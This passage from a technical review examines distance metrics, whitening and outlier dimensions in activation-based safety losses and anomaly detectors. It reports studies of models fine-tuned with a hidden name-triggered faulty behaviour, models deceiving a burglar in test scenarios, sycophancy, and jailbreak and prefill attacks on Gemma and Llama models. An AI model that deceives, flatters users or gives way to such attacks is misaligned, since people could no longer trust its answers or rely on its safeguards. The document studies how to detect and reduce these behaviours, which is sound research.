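Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed deleting the largest principal components $u_1,\dots,u_D$ after centring:

$$h \mapsto \tilde h - \sum_{k=1}^{D} (u_k\cdot \tilde h)\,u_k, \qquad \tilde h = h-\mu$$

They suggest a $D$ of about one hundredth of the number of dimensions, which would be 41 for a model with 4,096. This removes everything in those directions, including any content, and leaves the variances of the remaining components unequal. (The formula in the paper has $h$ instead of $\tilde h$ inside the sum, and *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) repeats it. That version leaves a constant behind in the deleted directions, which cancels from Euclidean distance but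 not from cosine.)

Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation. With $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances,

$$h \mapsto \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(h-\mu)$$

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied whitening to BERT sentence vectors in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*. They also describe a truncated version that keeps only the $k$ components with the largest variance. *Kernel-Whitening* (2022) points out that whitening removes only linear correlations. If one dimension is always the square of another, the two can be uncorrelated, and whitening will leave that relationship in place.

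According to Feucht, the common whitening formulas differ only by a final rotation, so they all give the same Euclidean distances. Implementations can still differ in scale. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) computes the covariance without dividing by the number of samples $N$. This leaves cosines unchanged but shrinks every squared distance by a factor of $N$, so a loss weight tuned for one version would be badly wrong for the other.

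A further option is to keep the activations and change the distance formula. Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences instead of squares. Canberra distance also divides each difference by the size of the two values, so no dimension can contribute more than 1:

$$\sum_i |h_i-h'_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i \frac{|h_i-h'_i|}{|h_i|+|h'_i|}$$

Rank-based metrics sort the values within each vector and compare their positions, so an enormous value counts only as the highest rank.

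In the earlier invented example, all 1,000 dimensions have a mean of 0. One has a standard deviation of 20, and each of the others has a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the high-variance dimension's share of the expected distance between unrelated activations.

| Repair | Share of the odd dimension |
|---|---|
| None, or centring | 62% |
| Unit length | 42% |
| Standardising | 0.1% |
| Removing the top component | 0% |
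| Whitening | 0.1% |
| Manhattan distance | 4% |
| Canberra distance | 0.1% |
| Squared differences in rank | 0.3% |

Here the high variance lies in one stored coordinate. If it lay along a direction that combined many coordinates with positive and negative weights, Manhattan distance, Canberra distance and ranks would lose most of their effect, as would standardising.

#### Two correlated dimensions

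Suppose two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An activation difference of $(10, 1)$ means that both dimensions rise, while $(10, -1)$ means that the first rises and the second falls.

| Difference | Squared distance | After standardising | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, 1)$ | 101 | 2 | 1.05 |
| $(10, -1)$ | 101 | 2 | 20 |

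Standardising corrects only the unequal scales. Whitening also accounts for the correlation, so the unusual combination counts 19 times as much as the usual one. This weighting is desirable in a detector of unusual inputs, but using it in a safety loss requires assuming that rare differences are relevant, which is not always true.

### When the choice of distance matters

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It covers 19 encoders, models that turn a text into a single vector, ranging from small sentence models to language models with seven billion parameters. Parupudi scored sentence pairs from seven datasets with 19 metrics, then used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the ranking by score matched the ranking by the datasets' labels, such as human similarity ratings.

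Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if its largest-variance dimension holds more than 1% of the total variance, and well spread otherwise. Nine encoders are crowded and ten are well spread. The table shows how much higher or lower the correlations for some of the metrics were than the correlation for cosine, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Metric | Ten well-spread encoders | Nine crowded encoders |
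|---|---|---|
| Rank-based | 0.000 | +0.053 |
| Canberra | −0.004 | +0.051 |
| Manhattan | −0.001 | +0.028 |
| Euclidean | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| Chebyshev | −0.042 | −0.115 |
| Dot product | −0.019 | −0.152 |

Using the best alternative for each encoder and dataset gives a gain over cosine of 0.055 on crowded encoders and 0.001 on well-spread ones. Cosine averages 0.324 on the crowded encoders and 0.602 on the others. Chebyshev distance uses only the largest gap between two vectors, so it does badly where one dimension has by far the largest gaps. Euclidean distance, which most of the safety losses use, does no better than cosine. Scaling every vector to unit length barely changes the gains.

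The share of variance in the largest dimension predicts an encoder's gain, with a linear correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.86. GPT-2 is an extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one dimension and a gain of 0.148, but the linear correlation is still 0.91 without it. The average cosine between random pairs is a worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. In E5-large, a sentence-embedding model, unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0.70, but the largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance and switching to other metrics brings no gain. Mistral-7B has a lower average cosine of 0.47, but its largest dimension holds 3.2% of the variance, and it is among the crowded encoders. This is consistent with the algebra, since a high-variance dimension changes the order of the pairs and a constant offset mostly does not.

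To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi deleted the top principal components and scored the pairs again. On crowded encoders, deleting one component raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.364 and shrank the best alternative metric's advantage by 38%. Deleting ten raised the correlation to 0.417 and shrank the advantage by 87%, while deleting ten random directions shrank it by only about 10%. On well-spread encoders, deleting the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions held useful information.

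Deleting ten components improved cosine by 0.093 on crowded encoders, clearly more than the 0.055 gained by switching to another metric. The experiment cannot show that the deleted directions contained no useful information, since a direction can distort cosine and still be informative. Parupudi did not test standardising or whitening. The vectors also represent whole texts, whereas most safety losses compare individual tokens.

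### Comparing the repairs

*Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) compared several repairs on one task, which was to find a sentence's English translation by choosing the sentence vector with the highest cosine. The test covered 36 languages, with about 1,000 sentences in each. In layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, dimension 588 has a mean of about −15 and accounts for 0.77 of an average cosine of 0.92.

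| Treatment of XLM-R | Average cosine | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 50.4% |
| Dimension 588 set to zero | not given | 53.0% |
| 18 large dimensions set to zero | 0.47 | 60.1% |
| Top components removed within clusters | about 0 | 69.0% |
| Whitening | about 0 | 70.0% |

Dimension 588 contributes most of the average cosine, but removing it adds less than three points of accuracy, which is expected if its value is nearly the same for every sentence. Whitening adds almost 20 points, so most of the problem must lie outside that dimension, either in other large dimensions or in combinations of dimensions that zeroing single ones cannot remove. The best two repairs also subtract a mean, and Hämmerl and colleagues do not report centring alone, so some of the 20 points may come from centring.

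Whitening had less effect on a version of XLM-R already trained on pairs of translated sentences. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 87.4%, but agreement with human similarity ratings fell slightly on all four test sets. Parupudi's well-spread encoders behaved in much the same way. Corrections such as whitening help lopsided embeddings but can harm those that are already well spread.

Mu and Viswanath studied older systems that give each word one fixed vector. They found that deleting two or three components improved agreement with human ratings of word similarity on all seven datasets for Word2Vec and on six of seven for GloVe, whose score fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on the other dataset, a set of 65 word pairs. The top two components strongly reflected how common a word is, which fits the later findings about outliers in BERT.

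Mu and Viswanath's results on analogies are more directly relevant to safety losses. In an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", the method subtracts one word vector from another before comparing anything. Deleting the dominant components improved analogies by only 0.4%, compared with 2.3% for word similarity. They suggest that the subtraction already cancels part of these components. Most of the safety losses also subtract one activation from another, so they may gain less from such repairs than similarity scores do.

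### Comparing a token with itself

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes a test that more closely resembles a safety loss. It measures how much one token's activation depends on another token by blocking the information that attention takes from the other token, recomputing the layer's output, and taking the cosine distance between the old and new outputs. For example, in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the model has to fill in "do", and "pictures" determines the answer. If the measure works, blocking "pictures" should produce a large distance between the outputs for the missing word.

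Timkey and van Schijndel recommended rescaling activations before measuring distances between them. In BERT, rescaling made no noticeable difference to how well the measure picked out the decisive words. Euclidean distance and a rank-based metric gave the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the method compares each token with itself rather than with other tokens, so the outlier dimensions have nearly the same values on both sides of the comparison and mostly cancel.

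Consistency training and retain losses similarly compare two versions of the activation for the same token, so the null result is a reason to doubt that they need a repair. But the evidence is limited. The measure only ranks the words within a sentence, so it would not detect a distortion that increased all the distances by the same factor. The test also keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training changes them, so an outlier dimension may not keep its value.

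### Whitening can make classification worse

The evidence for whitening is weaker when a classifier is trained on the activations. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) trained simple classifiers on sentence vectors from eight models, with and without whitening, on seven datasets. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. The average drop was 3 to 4 points for models with 768 dimensions, 7 points for an OpenAI model with 1,536, and 14 to 15 points for three Llama-based models with 4,096. On similarity ratings, whitening helped BERT and Llama but hurt the OpenAI model.

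The largest losses occurred where data was scarce. On one dataset with 3,777 sentences, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the Llama vectors, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8%. When a reference set has no more vectors than dimensions, whitening normally makes the squared distance between every pair exactly $2N$, where $N$ is the number of vectors. The distances then contain no information about which texts are similar. But a lack of data cannot be the only cause, because accuracy also fell by several points for the smaller models, even though some datasets had more than ten times as many sentences as dimensions.

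Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. They prove that, for models whose first layer is fully connected, the only information in the data that helps a model generalise is the dot products between pairs of examples. Whitening removes some of this information, and almost all of it when there are too few examples, as in the case above where all pairs are equally far apart.

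These results concern training on whitened inputs. A whitened safety loss would whiten only the difference it measures, not the model's inputs. The theorem therefore does not apply to it directly, but the problems with estimating $\Sigma$ do.

### Low-variance directions in anomaly detection

An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike those it was built on. Many detectors use Mahalanobis distance from the mean activation, which splits into one term per principal component:

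$$(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) = \sum_k \frac{\big((h-\mu)\cdot u_k\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A component with a small variance $\lambda_k$ gets a large weight. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested which components detection depends on in an image classifier with 512 dimensions. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the anomalies were pictures of house numbers. They measured detection by AUROC, the percentage of cases in which a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so guessing gives 50%.

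| Components used | AUROC for anomalies | Accuracy at classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Top 9 | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Other 503 | 94.1% | 20.5% |

Euclidean distance from the mean reached 89.3%. The low-variance components are thus enough to detect the anomalies, although they are nearly useless for the classifier's task. An unweighted distance would mostly miss this signal. But a whitened retain loss on this classifier would put most of its weight on 503 components that hardly affect how it sorts photographs, and little on the nine that do.

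Low-variance components are more informative in some models than in others. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated this kind of analysis on many large image models. In one, a vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet, most of the signal came from the low-variance end. In others, a few high-variance components were enough, and in some, nearly all components were necessary. They also generalised unit-length scaling to $h/\|h\|^{\beta}$, where $\beta=0$ leaves an activation unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives it unit length. The best value of $\beta$ varied a lot between models and datasets, so neither raw nor unit-length activations are a safe default.

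#### Language models with a hidden habit

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on a safety problem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained names from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained names from another, such as Bob. They built the detectors on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested whether they could flag the Bob-type behaviour on hard questions with new names.

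No detector worked across all models and tasks. The method with the best average whitens the new activations with the covariance of the trusted ones, then gives extra weight to the direction with the most unexpected variance. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama. Using more names generally made detection with plain Mahalanobis distance harder, which suggests that it had partly been detecting the names themselves. Mahalanobis distance and a neighbour-based detector did well on almost the same datasets, with a correlation of 0.97. The neighbour-based detector uses no covariance matrix, so how visible the behaviour was in the activations apparently mattered more than the choice of distance.

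#### Types of hallucination in GPT-2

Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, used whitening to look for differences between three kinds of false or unfounded text. The prompts either gave little context ("For example"), were misleading ("The seal was broken on the"), or were about things that do not exist ("The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"). Korun had GPT-2 small continue them, grouped activations from other texts into 40 clusters, and measured how closely each new activation matched its nearest cluster.

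Without whitening, that similarity was about 0.993 for every group. With whitening, it averaged 0.180 for misleading prompts, 0.172 for low-context prompts and 0.168 for nonexistent topics. The difference between misleading prompts and nonexistent topics was statistically significant in 8 of 20 runs, and the difference between misleading and low-context prompts in 3 of 20. These effects are weak, and the groups also differ in wording, which could make their activations differ even if the model hallucinates in the same way on all of them.

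The study also found a false positive. Another whitened measure separated low-context prompts from prompts about nonexistent topics in 13 of 20 runs with 15 prompts of each type, but in only one run with 30. Korun traced the result with 15 prompts to the top 16 components, which hold 98% of the variance. Repeating the runs had not exposed the problem because every run used the same prompts.

The strongest separation that Korun still considers real comes from the 256 lowest-variance components, which together hold less than 0.1% of the total variance. They distinguished misleading prompts from prompts about nonexistent topics in 16 of 20 runs. However, this analysis used only the original 15 prompts per type, so it could fail in the same way as the earlier result.

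### How whitening fails

#### Too few samples

A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries. Suppose the activations really vary equally in every direction, so there is nothing to correct. An estimate from a finite sample will still show some directions with more variance than others. For large samples, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory gives the range of estimated variances, relative to a true value of 1:

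$$\big(1-\sqrt{d/N}\big)^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \big(1+\sqrt{d/N}\big)^2$$

If 4,096-dimensional activations had a true variance of 1 in every direction, variances estimated from 8,192 independent activations, two per dimension, would range from 0.09 to 2.9. Whitening would then weight some directions 34 times as heavily as others, even though their true variances are equal. The ratio is still 3.7 with ten samples per dimension, and 1.5 with 100. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the number of texts matters as well as the number of tokens.

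If the sample is too small, new texts also look farther apart than the reference texts. With two samples per dimension, the average squared Mahalanobis distance roughly doubles on new data. Johnston and colleagues faced this shortage when fitting a related detector, and first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted data varied at all.

#### Noise in low-variance directions

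Whitening can make a distance depend mostly on low-variance components instead of high-variance ones. Suppose that activations have variances of 400, 1 and 0.0001 along three principal components. Two activations differ by 10 along the first, by 1 along the second and by 0.03 along the third, where the difference is rounding error. The squared distance is 101, and the first component accounts for 99% of it. Whitening reduces that share to 2%, but the rounding error then accounts for 88%.

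There are three standard remedies. A floor on the eigenvalues replaces any variance below a chosen minimum with that minimum. Adding a small constant to every variance, as Korun does, has nearly the same effect. Truncation drops the lowest components altogether. Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix, usually one with the same average variance $\bar\lambda$ in every direction:

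$$\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\bar\lambda\, I$$

The table shows what each remedy does to the three components' shares of the squared distance.

| Method | First component | Second component | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 99% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| Full whitening | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Floor of 0.01 | 19% | 75% | 7% |
| Truncation to two components | 20% | 80% | 0% |
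| Shrinkage, $\gamma=0.1$ | 79% | 21% | below 0.1% |
| Shrinkage, $\gamma=0.001$ | 22% | 77% | 0.6% |

Shrinkage with $\gamma=0.1$ undoes most of the correction from whitening. The dominant component raises the average variance to 134, and a tenth of that is much larger than the true variance of the second component. Standardising first would avoid this if the high variance lay in a stored dimension.

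Su, Cao and colleagues' results favour truncation. When they fitted whitening to the test data, keeping 256 of 768 components improved the scores of whitened BERT-base vectors on six of seven similarity datasets, and keeping 384 improved BERT-large on all seven. Truncated whitening is still used, for example in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) to choose training examples. But a safety loss that uses truncation doesn't penalise changes in any of the dropped directions, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's classifier shows that those directions can contain a real signal.

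The weights affect training as well as measurement. The gradient of a whitened squared distance is $2\Sigma^{-1}(h-h')$. In the three-component example, the same gap produces a gradient four million times as large along the third component as along the first. Without a floor or something similar, a training step small enough for the third component would be too small to be useful for the first.

#### The choice of reference data

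Whitening measures how unusual a difference is relative to a reference set, so changing the set changes the distance. Su, Cao and colleagues fitted the same transformation once on a general collection of sentence pairs written for a logic task and once on the test sentences without their labels. The scores below are correlations with human ratings for BERT-base, multiplied by 100.

| Reference data | STS-B | STS-16 | SICK-R |
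|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 59.0 | 69.8 | 63.8 |
| General sentence pairs | 68.2 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| Test sentences | 71.3 | 72.2 | 60.6 |

Fitting the transformation to the test sentences helps on the first dataset, does slightly worse than fitting it to the general collection on the second, and hurts on the third. Hämmerl and colleagues also fitted their transformations to the test data and acknowledge that this is impractical for single inputs. A safety loss has no obviously correct reference set. If researchers estimated $\Sigma$ from everyday web text, a direction that varies only in chemistry papers would have a tiny variance and therefore a huge weight, which might suit an unlearning method but ruin a retain term.

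Massive activations complicate the choice further. If a dimension is near 0 at most tokens and 1,000 at one token in 512, its standard deviation is about 44. Standardising then divides the ordinary values by 44, which nearly erases any information they contain, while the massive value is still more than 22 standard deviations from the mean. It is better to exclude such tokens when computing the statistics and treat them separately.

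A loss on matched pairs depends on the variance of the differences within pairs, not on the variance of the activations. Equalising the contributions of different directions to that loss would therefore require a covariance computed from those differences.

#### A covariance that changes during training

As training changes the activations, a covariance estimated from the original model becomes outdated. This is tolerable if the loss compares the model with a frozen copy and the activations stay close to their old values. It is a more serious problem in unlearning, which deliberately moves forget-set activations far from those values. If they move in directions that had almost no variance in the original model, the distance computed with the old covariance is huge even for a modest move.

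Updating the covariance, however, lets the model reduce the loss without bringing the two activations closer. If the standard deviation of activations on all other texts doubles, the whitened squared distance between a given pair falls by three quarters, even if neither activation has moved. Su, Cao and colleagues give a running update that adds one activation at a time and weights all of them equally. After 10,000 activations from the old model, another 1,000 from the changed model would make up only 9% of the average. An average that gradually discounts older activations would adapt faster but would be noisier.

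Models can be trained through a whitening step. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) builds on image models that use whitening to spread vectors out while another term pulls matched pairs together. Without something to spread them out, all the vectors could collapse to a single point. But an even spread is one of the goals for a model used only to produce sentence vectors. A language model must also keep predicting text, and the fine-tuning experiments with BERT and its relatives found that a less even spread usually worked better.

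## Training experiments that keep activations close

Self-other overlap, activation consistency training and latent adversarial training all use unweighted distances, and all have changed how models behave. Outlier dimensions therefore don't make these methods useless, though a different distance might work better. Two of the experiments below compare distances directly, and one found large differences while the other found none.

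### Less deception with most of the gap still there

Carauleanu and colleagues tested self-other overlap on Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and CalmeRys-78B. In their scenario, a burglar called Bob asks the model which room holds an expensive item that the model also wants to steal. The answer counts as deceptive if the model sends Bob to the room with a cheap item. The researchers trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) and froze the original weights. The loss compared attention outputs at layer 19, 20 or 57, depending on the model. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each trained model on 250 versions of the scenario with new rooms and objects.

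| Model | Deceptive answers, before and after | MT-Bench score, before and after | Self-other gap in MLP layers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6%, 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 | 0.107, 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100%, 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 | 0.527, 0.527 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100%, 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 | 0.593, 0.315 |

The loss of capability was small, given that MT-Bench scores open-ended conversation out of 10. The gap is the mean squared error between activations for the self and Bob versions of 52 prompts. Asking the models to be honest changed almost nothing.

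The size of the activation gap predicts behaviour poorly. Gemma's deception fell by 90 points while its gap in the MLP layers stayed the same. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured Gemma's attention layers, where the gap fell from 11 to 7.67, leaving about 70% of it. Either the part of the distance that matters for deception is small, or the training works for some other reason.

In an earlier workshop version of the study, Carauleanu and colleagues saved computation by training Mistral-7B to make the same predictions after both prompts, without using an activation distance. Deception fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, and the activation gap fell from 0.107 to 0.048, further than it did when the loss targeted activations. The two versions aren't strictly comparable because their starting rates of deception differ, but the effect doesn't depend on an activation distance.

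Carauleanu and colleagues don't break down the activation gap by dimension. If a few dimensions made up 95% of it, Mistral's 27% reduction could have come from those alone. The risk is probably lower than in the residual stream, because the loss is computed from the output of one attention step, and Chen and colleagues' survey of 24 models never found the largest activation there. The loss could also fall because both outputs shrink, and the study reports no activation lengths that would rule this out.

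It is also unclear what the models learned. In a treasure-hunt scenario, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 100% to 99.7%, while the two larger models' rates fell to zero. In an escape-room scenario, Mistral's rate fell from 98.8% to 59.2%, and the larger models' rates fell below 7%. In one answer, the trained Mistral told Bob the correct room and then explained that the plastic fork in the other room "is a decoy to mislead others". The model may have learned only to name the room with the expensive item.

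A useful control would apply the same loss to prompt pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the item. Carauleanu and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals and the honesty prompt. They did check that the trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When Bob and the model had seen the same kind of object in different rooms, the two smaller models always answered correctly about where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys answered correctly 95% of the time.

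The team's game-playing agents provide some evidence that an unweighted gap can track deception. With at least 500 episodes per seed, the average gap distinguished agents trained to deceive from honest ones with 100% accuracy. But these agents had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, so the results are weak evidence about the geometry of a transformer.

### Copying clean activations and training toward them

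If two activations agree in every dimension, it doesn't matter how a distance weights them. Irpan and colleagues tested this case before any training. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and replaced the activations at every layer and every prompt token with those for the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations only at layer 20 gave a rate of 65%.

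Activation consistency training raised the same model to 64%, about 40% of the improvement from copying everything. Distortion from outlier dimensions could explain part of the shortfall, but so could two other differences. The loss covered only the suffix that the two prompts share, and training changed only the attention weights.

The loss weight of 0.0001 is small mostly because the loss adds up squared differences over thousands of dimensions, so it is weak evidence that enormous activations dominate the loss. In a model with 5,000 dimensions, a weight of 0.0001 on the sum is the same as a weight of 0.5 on the mean squared error. Irpan and colleagues also trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which largely cancels the effect of any constant factor when there is only one loss.

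Irpan and colleagues report that training on all token positions led to "divergent behavior" but do not explain why. The clean and wrapped prompts have different lengths, so outside the shared suffix the loss may compare unrelated tokens. That alone could make training fail. The paper has no measurements that link the failure to massive activations.

#### Compared with training on outputs

Irpan and colleagues also tested bias-augmented consistency training, which works on outputs. It trains the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it originally gave to the clean one. The table shows how often each model avoided a suggested wrong answer and how often jailbreaks succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests.

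| Model | Avoids wrong answer: before | Activation training | Output training | Jailbreak success: before | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
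| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

Activation training and output training reduce sycophancy about equally well, but output training is much better at preventing jailbreaks. It also makes models refuse harmless requests more often. On one set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, Gemini answered 98% before training, 95% after activation training and 73% after output training.

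Activation training reduced jailbreaks by 69% to 81% in the Gemma 2 models but by only 18% to 26% in the Gemma 3 models. Jailbreaks may be harder to train away in Gemma 3, since output training, which uses no activation distance, was also less effective against them there. Massive activations do not easily explain the difference. Chen and colleagues found far larger peaks in Gemma 3 than in Gemma 2, but activation training reduced sycophancy nearly as much in Gemma 3 as in Gemma 2, and a model's peaks are the same in both tasks.

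During output training on Gemma 3 4B, the activation distance rose while sycophancy fell, but in the workshop version of self-other overlap, output training shrank the activation gap. An unweighted distance is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a model has become less sycophantic or deceptive, even if reducing that distance is one way to make it so.

### Four distances on the same model

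Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the method to other parts of the transformer. One version compares MLP states, the numbers inside an MLP after its nonlinear step and before it writes to the residual stream. They tried four distances on these states by training Gemma-3-4B on 4,000 sycophancy prompts for one epoch. They measured bias as how much more often the model picks a wrong answer when the user suggests it. Before training, the bias was 0.532.

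| Distance between MLP states | Bias after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.070 | 87% |
| Smooth absolute error | 0.094 | 82% |
| Mean squared error | 0.164 | 69% |
| Normalised mean squared error | 0.358 | 33% |

Smooth absolute error grows with the square of the gap when gaps are small and roughly linearly when they are large. With the usual threshold of 1, a gap of 10 has ten times the gradient of a gap of 0.1, compared with a hundred times under squared error. Cosine distance can't exceed 2 for any token, however large the norm of its activation. The order of the first three rows is therefore what we would expect if a few large gaps dominate squared error.

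The last row casts doubt on that reading. Gautam and colleagues scale each state to unit length before squaring the differences. The squared distance between unit vectors is twice their cosine distance, so its average over $d$ dimensions is $2/d$ times the cosine distance. The two losses therefore have the same minimum, and their gradients point the same way, yet one removed 87% of the bias and the other 33%. They suggest that normalising destroys informative differences in size between active and inactive features. That can't explain the gap, because dividing a vector by its length keeps the ratios between its features, and cosine distance ignores length too.

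The small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by is a more likely cause. With 10,000 dimensions, the normalised loss is 5,000 times smaller than the cosine loss, and Gautam and colleagues used the same learning rate for both. Adam would make up for most of that difference, but because of the constant, extremely small gradients can still produce small steps. If so, the 33% mainly reflects undertraining. The same doubt applies to the figures for mean squared error and smooth absolute error, since those losses also differ in scale from the cosine loss, and the other settings were the defaults for the cosine loss.

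#### How normalising can help or ruin a loss

Scaling activations to unit length stops long ones from dominating the loss, but it does harm if length helps determine the behaviour being studied, or if the scaling shrinks the loss so much that training barely changes the model. A team that normalises a loss therefore has to retune the learning rate or the loss weight before judging the result.

None of the four distances standardises the individual dimensions, so the experiment doesn't test the usual correction for outlier dimensions.

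Gautam and colleagues also did a separate run of the cosine distance with normalisation turned on, which gives a rough estimate of noise. The bias measure was 0.064 with normalisation and 0.070 without it. If this setting scales vectors to unit length, it can't change a cosine, so the difference of 0.006 is noise. The advantage of cosine over smooth absolute error is four times that difference, and its advantage over squared error is about 16 times. But each figure comes from one small model, one epoch of training and MLP states, which need not have the same outliers as the residual stream.

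Other settings mattered less than the choice of distance. Training all four attention matrices instead of two lowered the bias from 0.070 to 0.036, and applying the loss only to the last half of the layers raised it to 0.092. Giving later layers more weight changed it by at most 0.004. (Gautam and colleagues call the choice of matrices the only setting with a high impact, but their own numbers show a much larger effect for the distance.)

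#### Squared error on the residual stream

The same paper contains strong evidence that squared error can work well. In the main experiments, Gautam and colleagues used plain squared error on the residual stream, following Irpan and colleagues, and cosine distance on MLP states. The table gives the bias measure on MMLU questions.

| Model | Before | Squared error, residual stream | Cosine, MLP states |
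|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.520 | 0.001 | 0.039 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.451 | −0.008 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.202 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.378 | −0.002 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.198 | 0.011 | 0.025 |

Squared error removed nearly all of the measured bias and beat cosine in four of the five models. This doesn't establish that squared error is the better measure, because the two columns also differ in location. Still, an unweighted distance in the residual stream can be good enough, even in Gemma 3, the family with the largest known peaks. This is plausibly because the loss compares each token with itself in a nearly identical context, so the outlier values mostly cancel.

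This success is narrow. On a different set of sycophancy questions, written by Anthropic's models, Gemma-3-4B agreed with the user 90% of the time before training on squared error and 76% of the time after, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Output training barely changed Gemma-3-4B's bias on MMLU questions, from 0.520 to 0.524, although it had matched activation training in Irpan and colleagues' experiments. Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, which may explain some of the difference.

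### Similar changes from different distances

If outlier dimensions controlled what a model learns from squared error, training with a different distance should change what it learns. Gautam and colleagues' mechanistic experiments allow a rough check. They trained copies of Gemma-3-4B with squared error on the residual stream, with cosine distance on MLP states, and with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between probability distributions, on attention weights. For each copy, they measured how far activations shifted on average from the original model's on the same prompts.

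The three shifts pointed in similar directions. In layer 13, their average pairwise cosine similarity was about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. The shift from output training had a cosine similarity near zero with all three.

One or two large dimensions can produce a high cosine, and Gautam and colleagues don't report the cosine with such dimensions removed. Two controls make this explanation less likely. The shift from ordinary instruction training was much less similar to the other three shifts. If all fine-tuning moved the same outlier dimensions, it might have been similar too. Random vectors of the same length also had cosines near zero.

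Training with squared error also changed activations in a way that affects the model's answers, whatever the squared distance mostly measured. Gautam and colleagues took questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right. They copied a single activation, at layer 26 and the last prompt token, from the model trained with squared error into the original. This corrected 78% of the answers.

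### When the loss compares the wrong tokens

Activation matching can also fail for reasons unrelated to outliers. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. Tokens in the prompt come before those words and can't attend to them, so their activations are identical with and without the attack. Because the difference is zero in every dimension, rescaling can't make the distance informative.

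The results only partly support this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack raised compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before the training on squared error and by 50 after it. In Gemma-3-27B, the increase grew from 36 to 80 points. A loss of exactly zero has no gradient, so something else must have changed Gemma, perhaps rounding noise that the optimiser scaled up. Output training reduced the attack's effect to zero in both models.

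Gautam and colleagues also tried to stop Gemma-3-27B from producing distressed text when a user rejects its answers 20 times in a row. The table shows how often the final turn was highly distressed in conversations that began with ordinary user requests.

| Training | Highly distressed at turn 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Ordinary instruction training | 78% |
| Outputs | 0% |
| Residual stream, squared error | 90% |
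| MLP states, cosine | 89% |
| Attention weights, Jensen–Shannon | 85% |

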